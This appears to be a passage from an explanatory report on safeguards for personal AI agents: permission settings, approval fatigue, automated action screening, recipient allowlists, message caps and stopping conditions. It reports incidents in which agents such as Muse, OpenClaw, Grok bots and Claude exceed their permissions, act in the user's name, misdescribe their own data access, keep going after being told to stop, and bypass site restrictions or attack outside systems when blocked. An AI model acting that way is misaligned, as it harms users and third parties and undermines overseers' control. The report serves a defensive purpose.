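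Real products divide the scale differently. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings for connected apps: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, and allow all actions. None of these is a draft-only setting, but a user can get much the same effect by allowing only reading and having the agent put each draft in the chat. The low-risk setting requires the most trust in OpenAI's judgment, because the company decides which actions are low-risk. OpenAI's examples of actions that may need extra review include sending an invitation, editing a file and buying something, so the dinner agent might still have to ask about all 12 invitations.

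Muse users can let the agent read their email but not send any, according to Fast Company Middle East. They can also limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period, as Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) explains. Sentinel, a separate system, checks each of Muse's actions and allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user. For the dinner, permission to send email could expire the day after the party, so the user wouldn't have to remember to withdraw it.

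### "Allow always" and the sale of a keyboard

Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace in late September 2026. When he set up the job, Muse prepared a reply template for buyers that included his pickup address. It asked whether to allow such messages once or always, and he chose always.

Muse then sent the message to "everyone that gave me an offer", as Robb put it in Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you*. It also accepted one offer and arranged a pickup. The buyer arrived at the house late at night and sent a photo of the entrance, according to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*. Muse answered "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb didn't know about the visit. The buyer left without the keyboard and gave Robb a bad rating. Muse apologized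 to the buyer in Robb's name before telling Robb what had happened. Robb and the buyer later cleared up the misunderstanding, and the buyer came back for another item.

Robb first wrote that he had never agreed to any of this. After going through the records with Meta's team, he said he had allowed the messages but had expected the agent to check with him before it gave out the address or accepted an offer. Meta said it had found no breach of his privacy settings. According to Robb, it also promised to explain the permission more clearly.

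The single permission to "send messages to buyers" covered answering a question, revealing where Robb lives, accepting a price and claiming that he was at home. The earlier distinction between discussing a price and agreeing to one would have helped, because Robb thought he had delegated only the discussion.

Allowing messages one at a time might have prevented the visit, if Robb had kept reading them. He could also have left the address out of the template and given it to a buyer himself after accepting an offer. Even that might not have been enough, because his Marketplace profile also contained the address, according to *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a reprint of an Associated Press article.

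The permission doesn't explain everything that went wrong. For another item, Muse suggested to a buyer that Robb would accept $100 less than his stated minimum. Meta acknowledged the error.

### How closely people read approval requests

Asking for approval every time would be the safest way to let an agent act if users read every request. Meta executives told Axios that too many requests lead people to approve by reflex, and they designed Muse to ask mainly about sensitive actions. The best measurements of this problem come from Anthropic's Claude Code.

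Users of Claude Code approved 93% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. These rates alone don't show that users were careless, because an attentive user would also approve 97 of every 100 requests if 97 were harmless.

Anthropic therefore ran an experiment to test attention. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior Anthropic was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

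The decline fits *approval fatigue*, in which people pay less attention the more often software asks for approval. But fatigue can't be the main reason for the low score, since about 83% of the dangerous commands got through even early in a session. Some testers may not have understood the commands, and others may not have cared because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects. People might well check an email to their own sister more carefully, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with personal errands.

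Many Claude Code users also turn off some or all permission requests. As of June 2026, 62% had either clicked "don't ask again" for commands or used a mode that skips the requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. About 5% of active users of the command-line version had a rule allowing any command. Another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as permission to run any Python program, which can do almost anything an ordinary command can. Users may think such a rule is much narrower than it is, as Robb did with his template.

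Other companies sometimes encourage the habit. A help page from Audiense, which sells audience data, describes Claude's approval requests as a safety feature that can become annoying, then shows customers how to switch from "always ask" to "always allow". The switch is probably harmless when Claude is reading Audiense's own reports, but the advice teaches people to treat an approval request as a fault to fix.

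Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. Some of that gap must come from users who want a better plan, so it doesn't prove that users notice dangers more often when they review plans. Still, a plan shows what the agent is trying to do, which is hard to tell from one command.

The dinner user can apply this by grouping approvals. Suppose the agent writes to eight restaurants, answers each reply once, books a table, adds it to the calendar and sends 12 invitations. Approving each action separately would take 30 decisions. The user could instead approve three things: the text of the inquiry with the list of restaurants, the final booking with its terms, and the invitation with the names of all 12 guests. The agent could send ordinary follow-up questions without approval, as long as it doesn't accept anything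 in them. A wrong name would also be easier to spot in one list of 12 than in 12 nearly identical requests.

### Letting software screen the actions

Another way to reduce approval requests is to have a second AI system check each action before it happens. It lets routine actions through and blocks those that look destructive, hard to undo or outside what the user authorized. The agent can then look for a safer way to continue or ask the user. Anthropic calls its version *auto mode* and tested it on several sets of actions.

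| Who or what checked | Actions in the test | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Human testers | One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions | 86% |
| Auto mode | The same commands | 11% |
| Auto mode, March 2026 version | 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted | 17% |
| Auto mode, after improvements | Artificial attacks designed with Apollo Research, a safety company | 7% |

In the experiment with testers, adding human review to auto mode would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because people refused just six commands that auto mode allowed. In a separate test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees, the March version wrongly blocked 0.4%.

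These are Anthropic's tests of its own product. The 52 real actions are a small sample, but they are the cases most like a personal agent's mistakes, because the agent overstepped while trying to help. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the screening detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it might treat a vague instruction to clean something up as permission to overwrite a shared history, or approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Human assistants can make the same mistake, as can users who click "always".

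Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, using only those its safety system had already flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves and may have used manual approval for different kinds of work. Another AI model graded the sessions.

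In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, but its published figures cover only Claude Code. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Similarly, it would be sensible for a personal agent's user to let screening handle routine actions and to personally approve the few that would be hard or expensive to reverse, such as accepting a cancellation fee.

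### When the agent can see more than the user thinks

Approvals affect only the actions that prompt a request for approval. An agent can read a great deal without asking if the user didn't understand the scope of a permission or has forgotten granting it.

#### Jason Aten's messages

Jason Aten, a technology columnist at Inc., installed Muse on an iPhone and on a Mac he keeps for testing agents. On September 19, 2026, Muse sent him an article idea drawn from a private conversation in Apple's Messages app, in which he had told his podcast cohost why he was keeping last year's iPhone. When he asked how it knew about the conversation, Muse replied that it had seen notifications on the Mac.

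Aten doubted this. Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* reports that he found Muse had been syncing his Messages database and had reached row 187,462. Aten took this to mean that Muse had processed thousands of items, although a row number is a position in a database, not a count of messages read. Centrum.cz's *Metin agent Muse tvrdil, že viděl jen notifikace* reports that Meta executive David Singleton later acknowledged that Muse had described its access incorrectly.

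Meta denied that Muse had read anything without permission. Its spokesperson Andy Stone, quoted in Reuters' *Apple says it will flag AI requests for Mac data*, said a user has to turn on two settings before Muse can read Messages. One is *Full Disk Access*, a Mac setting that lets an app read nearly all the data on the computer. The other is the Messages connector inside Muse. Aten replied that Full Disk Access was off and that Muse didn't appear in the list of apps that had requested it.

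The technical evidence mostly favors Meta on this point. The software developer Manton Reece wrote a short program to test whether he could open the Messages database on his own Mac. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) reports that the system refused unless he granted Full Disk Access, and that trying to get in through another app triggered a warning Aten would have noticed. Another developer, Jeff Johnson, tried to reproduce Aten's experience and concluded that Aten must have granted the access at some point.

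Heer (2026), in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, finds Aten's account confusing and reads a follow-up column as suggesting that Aten turned Full Disk Access on and later off. That would fit both sides' evidence, because Muse could have kept whatever it copied while it had access. But it wouldn't explain Aten's claim that he found the Messages connector turned on in Muse's settings even though he had explicitly declined to connect it.

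The two settings also protect users differently. macOS enforces Full Disk Access, so an app without it can't open the database, whatever its maker intends. The connector is a switch in Meta's own software. Patrick Wardle, a Mac security expert quoted in TecnoAndroid's *macOS, Apple cambia l’Accesso completo al disco dopo il caso Muse*, points out that any app with Full Disk Access can read chats, browsing history and much else. Once a user has granted Muse that access, only Meta's software keeps it out of the messages.

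Full Disk Access is a poor permission for agents for other reasons too. In *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening*, Tsai (2026) describes developing a spam filter that needs access to the user's mail but not their messages or browsing history. The Mac didn't let him request access to mail alone, and it doesn't show users what an app did with its access. According to Fortune (2026), ChatGPT's plugin for Messages requires Full Disk Access and two other broad permissions, although OpenAI says enabling the plugin doesn't by itself cause it to start reading conversations.

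In early October, Apple promised stricter controls. By mid-November it was testing a new approach to Full Disk Access in a trial version of macOS 27.3, as The Eclectic Light Company notes.

#### What Meta's employees reported

Some of Meta's own staff had similar surprises. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (November 2026) draws on more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted actions by Muse. One employee wrote that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app she had never connected to Muse. A colleague found that Muse had default permission to read notifications on Android phones, which often include the text of incoming messages.

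Reuters then repeated the test with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society. When they asked Muse to read Signal messages on an Android phone, it read them from the notifications. On an Apple laptop, it used screenshots and the accessibility tools that help people with disabilities operate a computer. Both times it bypassed Meta's connectors and relied on permissions from the initial setup. An iPhone blocked the same requests.

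Encryption didn't help, because it protects a message in transit between two phones, and the agent reads the message after it arrives. Muse can read Signal messages even though Signal isn't on its list of connectors, so a user who checks the list could reasonably assume it can't.

Meta called the examples "isolated incidents" and said Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. Google likewise said Android users have to deliberately grant access to notifications. These statements don't necessarily contradict the employee's post about a default. People may have tapped "allow" during setup without realizing that a general request about notifications could include their private chats.

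Other posts are harder to interpret. One employee received two bank balances during a chat about fishing weather, although he had never discussed banking with Muse. Meta said the model had made up many such messages, and Reuters couldn't determine whether the balances belonged to anyone. Another employee reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. If true, this conflicts with Meta's assurance that Muse can't buy anything without approval, unless the employee had approved such purchases in advance.

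#### Taking access back

After these cases, a careful user would check the privacy settings on the phone or computer as well as the agent's list of connected apps. The relevant settings are Full Disk Access, Accessibility and Screen Recording on a Mac, and notification access on an Android phone.

How the user withdraws a permission also matters. OpenAI warns that changing an app's permission doesn't disconnect the account, so an agent set to "always ask" still has access to it. Telling the agent to stay away offers even less protection. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* reports findings from NewCore, a company that sells security for AI agents. NewCore found that two of xAI's Grok Bot agents made 31 attempts in five days to open apps on its employees' accounts. One owner had told the bot four times not to act on its own, and the next morning it tried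 every app it had ever been connected to. None of the attempts reached any employee data. The setting that let the bot act unprompted was on by default, and xAI added a way for team administrators to turn it off after NewCore reported the problem.

Disconnecting an account only stops future access. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told the Associated Press that there is "no taking back" what an agent has already seen. So it is safer to start with little access and add more when a task fails for lack of it. The dinner agent could start with the calendar and one contact group, and get access to the inbox only if restaurants will reply only by email.

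### User error or design error

Developers often respond to such stories by pointing to the user's actions. Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, told Bloomberg in February 2026 that the main security breaches come from users who don't read the project's guidelines, although he acknowledged that no setup is perfectly secure. He described OpenClaw as a tool for technically skilled people who understand the risks. Meta says that users decide what access Muse gets, and its terms of service hold them responsible for what the agent does.

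This argument has some merit. Robb did choose "allow always", and he said so publicly once he had seen the records. No company can let an agent act for people and guarantee that they will never regret a permission. An agent that asked about everything would be tedious to use and, based on the evidence from Claude Code, might not be much safer.

Aten argues that the design would be at fault even if he had unknowingly clicked something, because a company shouldn't build a system whose users are surprised by what they allowed. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who teaches at Harvard, goes further and holds whoever releases an agent responsible for the harm it causes. He compares the company to a dog owner who blames the dog for going rogue after it bites someone.

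The comparison is not clear-cut, since Meta could reply that the dog belongs to the user. Control seems a better guide than ownership to who is responsible. Meta runs Muse on its own servers, writes the text of the approval screens and chooses the defaults, and users can't change any of that. Someone who installs OpenClaw runs it on their own machine and can rewrite any part of it, so Steinberger's defense is stronger for his project than it would be for a consumer app with more than 10 million downloads. But his defense grew weaker as OpenClaw spread to people who couldn't have judged the risks.

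Meta could help resolve part of the dispute by asking a few hundred new users, right after setup, what they think "allow always" permits the agent to do. If 5% got it wrong, Robb's mistake would look like carelessness, and if half did, the wording would be the problem. Meta gave no such figure in its replies to Robb, Aten or Reuters. The closest evidence is Anthropic's experiment, in which more than five in six professional testers approved a dangerous command. When so many people make the same mistake, telling them to be more careful is unlikely to help much.

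The argument that users choose what an agent can access also doesn't account for the other people it affects. Robb's buyer, Aten's cohost and the sister on Signal didn't choose any settings. Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech told the Associated Press that an agent that reads its user's inbox also reads what friends and family wrote, whether or not they agreed. The law may not settle the matter soon. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, argues that traditional agency law fits AI agents badly because it requires the agent's consent, its authority to change another party's legal position, and that party's control over the agent.

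Robb suggested a smaller remedy, labeling automatic replies "Sent By Muse". The buyer outside his house would then have known that software had written the message that somebody was home.

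## Limiting whom the agent may message

Reducing the number of messages an agent sends requires limiting whom it may contact and how often. Labeling the messages, as Robb suggested, wouldn't reduce their number. In early 2026, one OpenClaw user ran into problems without such limits.

### Chris Boyd's 500 messages

Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, began trying out OpenClaw in late January. According to Bloomberg, he first had it collect relevant news stories and send him a digest at 5:30 every morning. Then he gave it access to iMessage, Apple's messaging service. The agent sent more than 500 messages to Boyd and his wife, and also messaged random contacts.

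Boyd called OpenClaw "half-baked" and said it had come out far too early. "I realised it wasn't buggy. It was dangerous," he told Bloomberg. He has since added his own security patches to its code. Steinberger replied that the program is "simply not done yet". He disputed that he had released it too early, since he develops it in public and anyone can take part.

The cause isn't publicly known. Bloomberg doesn't report what Boyd had asked the agent to do with iMessage, what the messages contained or how quickly they went out, and neither Boyd nor the project seems to have published a technical explanation. A vague instruction could easily lead to a few unwelcome messages, but sending hundreds looks more like a software fault.

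OpenClaw's developers have dealt with at least two iMessage problems that could make an agent send extra messages. If the agent shares its user's account, its messages to the user can come back looking like new ones from the user, and the agent may answer itself. A code change titled *fix(imessage): dedupe reflected self-chat duplicates (#38440)* makes the harness drop these copies. Apple's servers can also deliver a backlog of old messages at once after a connection is lost, and an agent might answer every one. The harness now ignores most of that backlog, according to OpenClaw's *iMessage*.

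Nobody has linked either problem to Boyd's case. The first could have filled his own chat but wouldn't explain the messages to other people. The second might explain them. If a fault of this kind was the cause, better wording would not have helped him. A limit of 20 messages a day, enforced by software outside the faulty part, would have stopped the flood after 20 messages.

### Why a stray message is hard to put right

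When an agent sends an unwanted message, the recipient deals with most of the trouble, whereas the user who chose the agent deals with most of it when the agent deletes a file or buys the wrong thing. The user may also have a backup of the file or be able to get a refund. If the agent writes from the user's own number, the recipient can stop the messages only by blocking the user too.

The recipient also has little reason to doubt a message from a friend's account. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* points out that people don't always know whether someone in a conversation has let a chatbot into it. The recipient may act on a message before anyone corrects it, as the buyer with Robb's address did.

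Some apps let the sender retract a message for a limited time, but the recipient may already have read it. An OpenClaw agent can retract its own iMessages only if the user has turned off System Integrity Protection, which OpenClaw describes as one of the Mac's core protections. Few people would weaken their computer's security in advance so that an agent could retract its mistakes. If the protection is still on, the user has to retract or explain the messages personally, which would take a long time if the agent had sent 500.

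### When a friend counts as an unknown sender

OpenClaw can also write to a user's friends without any decision by the model. By default, most of its messaging channels use *pairing*, a check on who may talk to the agent. OpenClaw's *Pairing* describes the procedure:

1. Someone the owner hasn't approved writes to the agent's account.
2. The harness holds the message back from the model and replies with an eight-character code.
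3. The owner approves or dismisses the request. If the owner does nothing, it expires after an hour.

This works well when the agent has its own phone number, because a stranger who writes to it gets a code and a malicious message never reaches the model. But if the agent is connected to the user's personal number, every friend who hasn't been approved is treated as an unknown sender and gets the same kind of reply, which would probably confuse them. A setup guide from E2B, a company that runs agents on rented computers, shows an example on Telegram. The reply begins "OpenClaw: access not configured" and tells the sender to ask "the bot owner" for approval.

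OpenClaw's *Security and access control* answers "No" to whether the agent will message a user's WhatsApp contacts, then explains that unknown senders get a pairing code. The answer is correct in that pairing never starts a conversation, but a friend who isn't yet paired and writes first still receives an automatic reply that the user didn't write.

#### Michael Gu's girlfriend

This happened to Michael Gu, who runs the technology site Boxmining, in a case separate from Boyd's. Gu (2026) explains in *My OpenClaw Randomly Messaged My Girlfriend* that he had moved his agent from WhatsApp to Discord, another chat app, and thought he had disconnected WhatsApp. While he slept, the harness tried to restore the connection. His girlfriend's WhatsApp messages then triggered several pairing replies, which she saw when she woke up. Gu woke up to a Discord notice that WhatsApp required pairing.

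He found that OpenClaw's settings file still contained his WhatsApp details and that WhatsApp still listed OpenClaw as a linked device. Removing one does not remove the other, so a user who wants to disconnect an agent has to check both the agent's settings and the messaging app's.

The model never saw the girlfriend's messages, so Gu could not have prevented the replies by telling the agent never to write to her. The replies came from an enforced limit designed to keep unapproved people away from the model. The limit worked as intended, but on this account the unapproved people were Gu's friends.

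An anonymous blog post, *The WhatsApp Security Nightmare* (2026), describes a similar surprise. The author's mother-in-law received a "pairing code" from the author's number, and the author feared that someone could use it to take over the WhatsApp account. The code may have been an OpenClaw pairing code, which at most lets the recipient talk to the agent, and only if the owner approves. This is a guess, because the author never found out what triggered the message.

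Pairing replies probably don't explain Boyd's 500 messages. Under the rules OpenClaw documented in early February 2026, each request lasted an hour and a channel could hold three at a time. If Boyd approved nobody, the harness could send about three codes an hour, so 500 would have taken almost a week. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) appeared on February 4, only days after he started using the program.

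The developers knew about the risk before either case. Clawdbot's *docs* (2026), updated on January 8, recommended a separate phone number and called the personal number a fallback. They told anyone using the fallback to turn on "self-chat mode" and allow only their own number, partly to avoid spamming contacts. According to a copy of the documentation at OpenClaw Lab, choosing a personal number during setup now applies both settings automatically. That protects more people than a warning does, because users don't have to read the instructions.

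### What each safeguard prevents

The same dinner agent could run with any of these safeguards or with several at once.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| A separate account for the agent | Automatic replies to people who write to the user's own number | The agent writes to the wrong people from its own number |
| A recipient allowlist | Messages to strangers or to the wrong Sam | A guest gets the wrong message, or the same one 50 times |
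| Drafts only | Messages from the model that the user hasn't sent | The user sends a bad draft without reading it |
| Replies only | New conversations with people who haven't written | Unwanted answers to anyone who has |
| Caps per recipient and per day | Floods of messages | Every mistake below the cap |
| A delay before sending | Mistakes the user notices in time | Mistakes nobody looks at, for example overnight |

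#### A separate account

OpenClaw recommends giving the agent a separate phone number and email account in most setups. On a Mac, the agent can have its own Apple ID and user profile, which also keeps its messages separate from the user's. Nous Research, which makes a competing agent called Hermes, gives another reason for using a separate number. WhatsApp may restrict accounts that connect through unofficial software, and a separate number means the user risks losing the agent's number rather than their own.

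But the dinner guests may ignore an invitation from a number they don't know. The user could tell them about the number beforehand, or send the 12 invitations personally and let the agent handle the restaurants.

#### Allowlists for senders and for recipients

The allowlist in OpenClaw's iMessage settings controls only who may write *to* the agent. A user who enters just their own number could easily think the agent can't message anyone else. Limiting outgoing messages takes a separate check, such as a hook that cancels any message to an address that isn't on a list. austinmao's *ClawWrap* provides a ready-made check of this kind for email, WhatsApp, Slack and SMS, though it is a small project by an outside developer.

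Nylas, a company that connects software to email accounts, added outgoing rules for agents in April. The rules check every recipient, including anyone blind-copied, against a list and block a forbidden email before it is sent, according to *Outbound restrictions for Agent Accounts* (2026). In a separate guide, Nylas suggests starting with a list of approved domains, the part of an address after the @ sign. This suits a business that writes to one or two companies. For a private user, allowing gmail.com would let the agent email a large share of the world's inboxes, so the dinner list should contain 12 full addresses.

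An allowlist doesn't check what a message contains. By default, OpenClaw combines direct iMessage conversations into one session, so the agent may have one guest's messages in its context while it answers another. Reuters reports that Muse sent users chats that seemed meant for other people, though the model may have made some up.

#### Drafts and replies

OpenClaw advises against giving an agent full autonomy over personal messages and suggests letting it write drafts for the user to approve. ChatGPT's plug-in for Apple Messages lets users either approve messages or have them sent automatically.

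How the user gives approval matters too. The Korea Herald's *AI sent message without consent?* describes a user of Google's Gemini who was discussing an imaginary plan to smuggle themselves into China. At dawn, Gemini sent a text generated in that conversation to a colleague the user barely knew. Google said the user may have answered "yes" when Gemini asked whether to send it. In a long conversation, a user can easily mean "yes" to something else. Mistaken approval is less likely if the user has to open a draft, see the recipient's name and press a send button.

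A replies-only rule lets the agent answer people without messaging anyone new. It would have kept Heyneman's agent from texting strangers about Davos. It would not have helped Gu's girlfriend, because each pairing message was a reply to her.

Software also needs a precise test for what counts as a reply. Nylas classifies an email as a reply if it refers to an earlier message, so an agent could add new people to a reply. Nylas therefore suggests that the program take the recipients from the original message and let the agent write only the text. Invitations start new conversations, so the dinner agent would need an exception for the 12 guests.

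#### Caps and delays

Nylas suggests caps of 50 emails an hour and 200 a day as a starting point. These may suit a company, but they're too high for a household. In the earlier school-inbox example, the faulty agent wrote to 20 families every half hour. At 40 messages an hour, it would never have reached the hourly cap, and the daily cap would have stopped it only after 200 messages.

Nylas' sample program counts emails rather than recipients toward its limit, so one email to 100 people counts as one. It also keeps the count in temporary memory, so restarting the program resets it to zero.

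The sample's check for duplicate messages can also fail. Nylas won't send the same request twice within an hour if both copies carry the same key, but the sample program creates a new key for every send request. If the agent mistakenly tries to invite Sam again, the second invitation goes out. A key made from the guest and the purpose, such as "Sam, invitation", would catch a repeat within the hour, and a permanent record of sent messages would catch one the next day.

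A delay helps with mistakes that are obvious to the user but hard to describe in a rule. Suppose the harness holds each invitation for 15 minutes and shows the user the queue. If last year's guests appear in it, the user can cancel the invitations before anyone gets one. This works only if the user looks, so the harness should hold messages written at night until morning. Delays work less well for messages to the restaurants, because a manager holding a table for an hour may not wait for three slow exchanges.

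### The 25th message

The dinner instruction allows one invitation per guest. If the user also wants the agent to send each guest one reminder a week before the party, the agent needs to send at most 24 messages, so software should block the 25th.

If the only limit is a total of 24 messages, the agent could send all 24 to one guest or to 24 strangers. A cap of two messages per person would still let an agent with 300 contacts send 600. An allowlist of the 12 guests, combined with a cap of two messages each, prevents the agent from messaging anyone else and limits the total to 24.

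The total cap is still worth having as a backup. If the allowlist includes everyone in the contact group "Birthday dinner" and someone adds 30 colleagues to that group, the two other limits would permit 84 messages, but the total cap would stop the agent at 24.

The message limit has to apply to the whole job. A cap of 12 messages a day would allow 252 over three weeks. The limit should also cover all the agent's channels together, since an agent that can't send another WhatsApp message might switch to email. The harness should count every attempt to send a message, because an app sometimes reports an error after the message has gone out, and the agent then tries again.

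The agent needs an allowlist of the eight restaurants and a separate cap on messages to them. A cap of 16 lets it send each restaurant one inquiry and answer one reply. Messages to the user need their own limit, since some agents keep writing to a user who has stopped answering.

A guest may also ask a question, such as whether there is parking. If the answer counts toward the cap of two, that guest won't get a reminder. The user could allow one extra reply for each message a guest sends, but a guest's automatic vacation reply could then set off an endless exchange. A reasonable compromise would be to allow two extra replies per guest and raise the total cap from 24 to 48. With only 12 guests, it may be simpler to keep the cap at 24 and have the harness pass any further message to the user as a draft.

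## Deciding when the agent must stop

A cap of 24 messages keeps the dinner agent from sending the guests too many messages, but once it reaches the cap, it can still keep searching, reloading booking pages and running up costs. The user also has to decide when the agent should stop or pause. It should do so in five situations, and an agent that handles one of them well can still fail at another.

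| Situation | Wording for the dinner | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| The task is done | "You are finished when the restaurant has confirmed in writing, the booking is in my calendar, all 12 invitations are out and you have switched off any timer you set for this job." | The agent repeats finished work, or ends with a part missing |
| The agent is blocked | "If the same step fails twice, or the next step needs access I haven't given you, leave it and tell me what is in the way. A clear report counts as a good result." | The agent works around the obstacle |
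| A cap is reached | "Use at most 200 tool calls and $30 of tokens on the whole job. If you have no booking by January 9, stop and send me your shortlist." | A loop runs until someone notices the bill |
| The user says stop | "When I write STOP, send nothing, book nothing and start nothing. Then list what you have already sent and booked." | The agent agrees, then starts again at the next timer |
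| The user falls silent | "If I don't answer a question, remind me once after 24 hours. After another 24 hours, pause until I write." | The agent pesters the user, or takes silence as a yes |

Someone could tell from the log whether the agent had followed each of these lines, unlike "stop when you've done enough". But the lines only state constraints, and software can enforce some of them much better than others.

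### When the task is done

In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, in *Agents of Chaos*, gave six OpenClaw agents their own email accounts and invited 20 AI researchers to try to break them over two weeks. One of the first problems arose without an attack. An agent told to "check your email and respond when appropriate" kept replying to emails it had already answered, because the instruction had no stopping condition. The team first told it to work out its own way of tracking replies and eventually restricted it to unread emails. Opening an email normally marks it as read, so each email can trigger only one reply.

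The team later tried to cause loops on purpose. A researcher asked an agent called Ash to look for recently changed files and keep checking until nothing had changed. Ash found one, waited about three minutes and ended the job. The researcher then asked it to write the time of each check into a file and watch whether that file went out of date. Every check now changed the file, so the job had no natural end. Ash started two background programs that would run forever and reported "Setup Complete!"

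A user can easily write a condition with the same flaw. If the dinner agent must continue until it has answered every guest's message, each reply may prompt a thank-you that needs another reply. "All 12 invitations are out" is safer because nothing the agent does later can make it false. The line about timers covers the other half of Ash's mistake, ending its turn while the programs it had started kept running.

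These agents had wider powers than OpenClaw recommends, and the researchers were looking for failures rather than measuring how common they are. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports how often different kinds of failure occurred in 1,642 recorded runs of systems in which several agents share a job. In 12.4% of the failures, the agents didn't recognize that it was time to stop, and in 6.2% they stopped too early, for a total of almost a fifth. In another 15.7%, the agents repeated a step, and a clear test for "done" might also have prevented some of these failures.

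The models in those runs included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, which are now old, and a single agent may fail in different proportions from a team. The percentages are shares of failures, so they don't measure how likely any one job is to go wrong. They are still a reason to guard against both errors, since a rule that only makes an agent stop sooner would make it stop too early more often.

An agent can stop too early by handing in its work while a question is still open. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) calls this "filing with a request outstanding" and matches it to premature termination in the 2025 study. The dinner agent would do this if it asked a restaurant for 13 seats and sent the invitations before hearing back. Requiring written confirmation gives the agent something specific to wait for.

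The optional reminder a week before the party makes it harder to define when the task is finished. If the agent sends the invitations on January 5 and has to send the reminders on January 16, it has nothing to do for 11 days, but a half-hourly timer would wake it 528 times. OpenClaw can also schedule a job for a particular time, so the user could ask for one job on January 16 and have the agent end its other work on January 5.

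### When the agent is blocked

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company describes most of the behavior as persistence, in which a model that couldn't finish a task as given worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic said the cases it had identified so far had "minimal real-world impact", according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. A list of such cases can't show how often models do this, because it leaves out the runs in which a model met an obstacle and stopped.

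Training may partly explain why agents bypass restrictions. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards* reports that Anthropic is removing or fixing training exercises that rewarded models for getting around the limits of their tools. A model trained on such exercises could learn to treat a restriction as a problem to solve.

A user's wording might push an agent in the same direction. The testing company Trajectory Labs gave agents based on Google's Gemini 4 an impossible task and often told them "NEVER stop, NEVER give up", according to Daily Caller News Foundation. Some of the agents tried to break into an outside organization's website. The impossible task may have mattered more than the wording, but it is still unwise to add "do whatever it takes" to an everyday request such as booking dinner.

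Even an agent that tries to stop can miss the right moment. In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. "Stop before the last step" works only if the agent can tell which step is last, and that varies between restaurant websites. The user could instead write "stop as soon as you have chosen a date and time, before you enter my name", which refers to a point the agent can see in advance.

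The agent also needs a working way to end a task it can't complete. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes a January 2026 test in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own task impossible. It tried and failed to exit eight times and kept looking for ways to finish, which led it to attack a machine belonging to an outside organization. For the dinner agent, the instruction "a clear report counts as a good result" gives it an acceptable way to end without a booking. The harness also has to accept that report as the end of the job. If a timer restarts the job with the same instructions half an hour later, the agent will face the same obstacle again.

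Software can stop an agent that doesn't stop itself. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a check that looks for models trying to get out of a test environment. When it finds an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Many ordinary limits only block the action, which leaves the agent free to try another route. A personal agent's harness could similarly pause the whole job after, say, three blocked actions and notify the user.

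Users may not want an agent that gives up at every obstacle either. Even when told to act on their own, the agents in *Agents of Chaos* rarely used their timers to do so and usually asked their owners for detailed instructions. For the dinner, it helps to say which alternatives are allowed. If one restaurant is full, the agent should try the next. If a restaurant's website refuses a party of 13, the agent shouldn't book tables for six and seven under two names.

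### When the agent reaches a cap

Caps on steps, time and tokens stop an agent that doesn't notice it is finished or blocked. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) refers to a catalog of 63 documented incidents in working systems, including runaway loops, endless retries and far higher token use than planned.

Each kind of cap guards against a different problem. A cap on steps ends a fast loop, such as 50 searches in two minutes, and a cap on time ends a process that hangs without taking any steps. A cap on tokens limits the bill, which can rise much faster than the number of steps because the harness resends the whole context to the model at every step.

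If the context starts at 20,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000, a run of *n* steps uses 20,000*n* + 1,000 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens. Thirty steps use about 1.0 million tokens and 60 steps use about 3.0 million, so doubling the number of steps almost triples token use.

Like the cap on messages, these caps have to cover the whole job. Even with OpenClaw's default limit of 10 minutes per heartbeat run, 48 runs a day could add up to eight hours of work. A cap on steps that resets with each run has the same problem.

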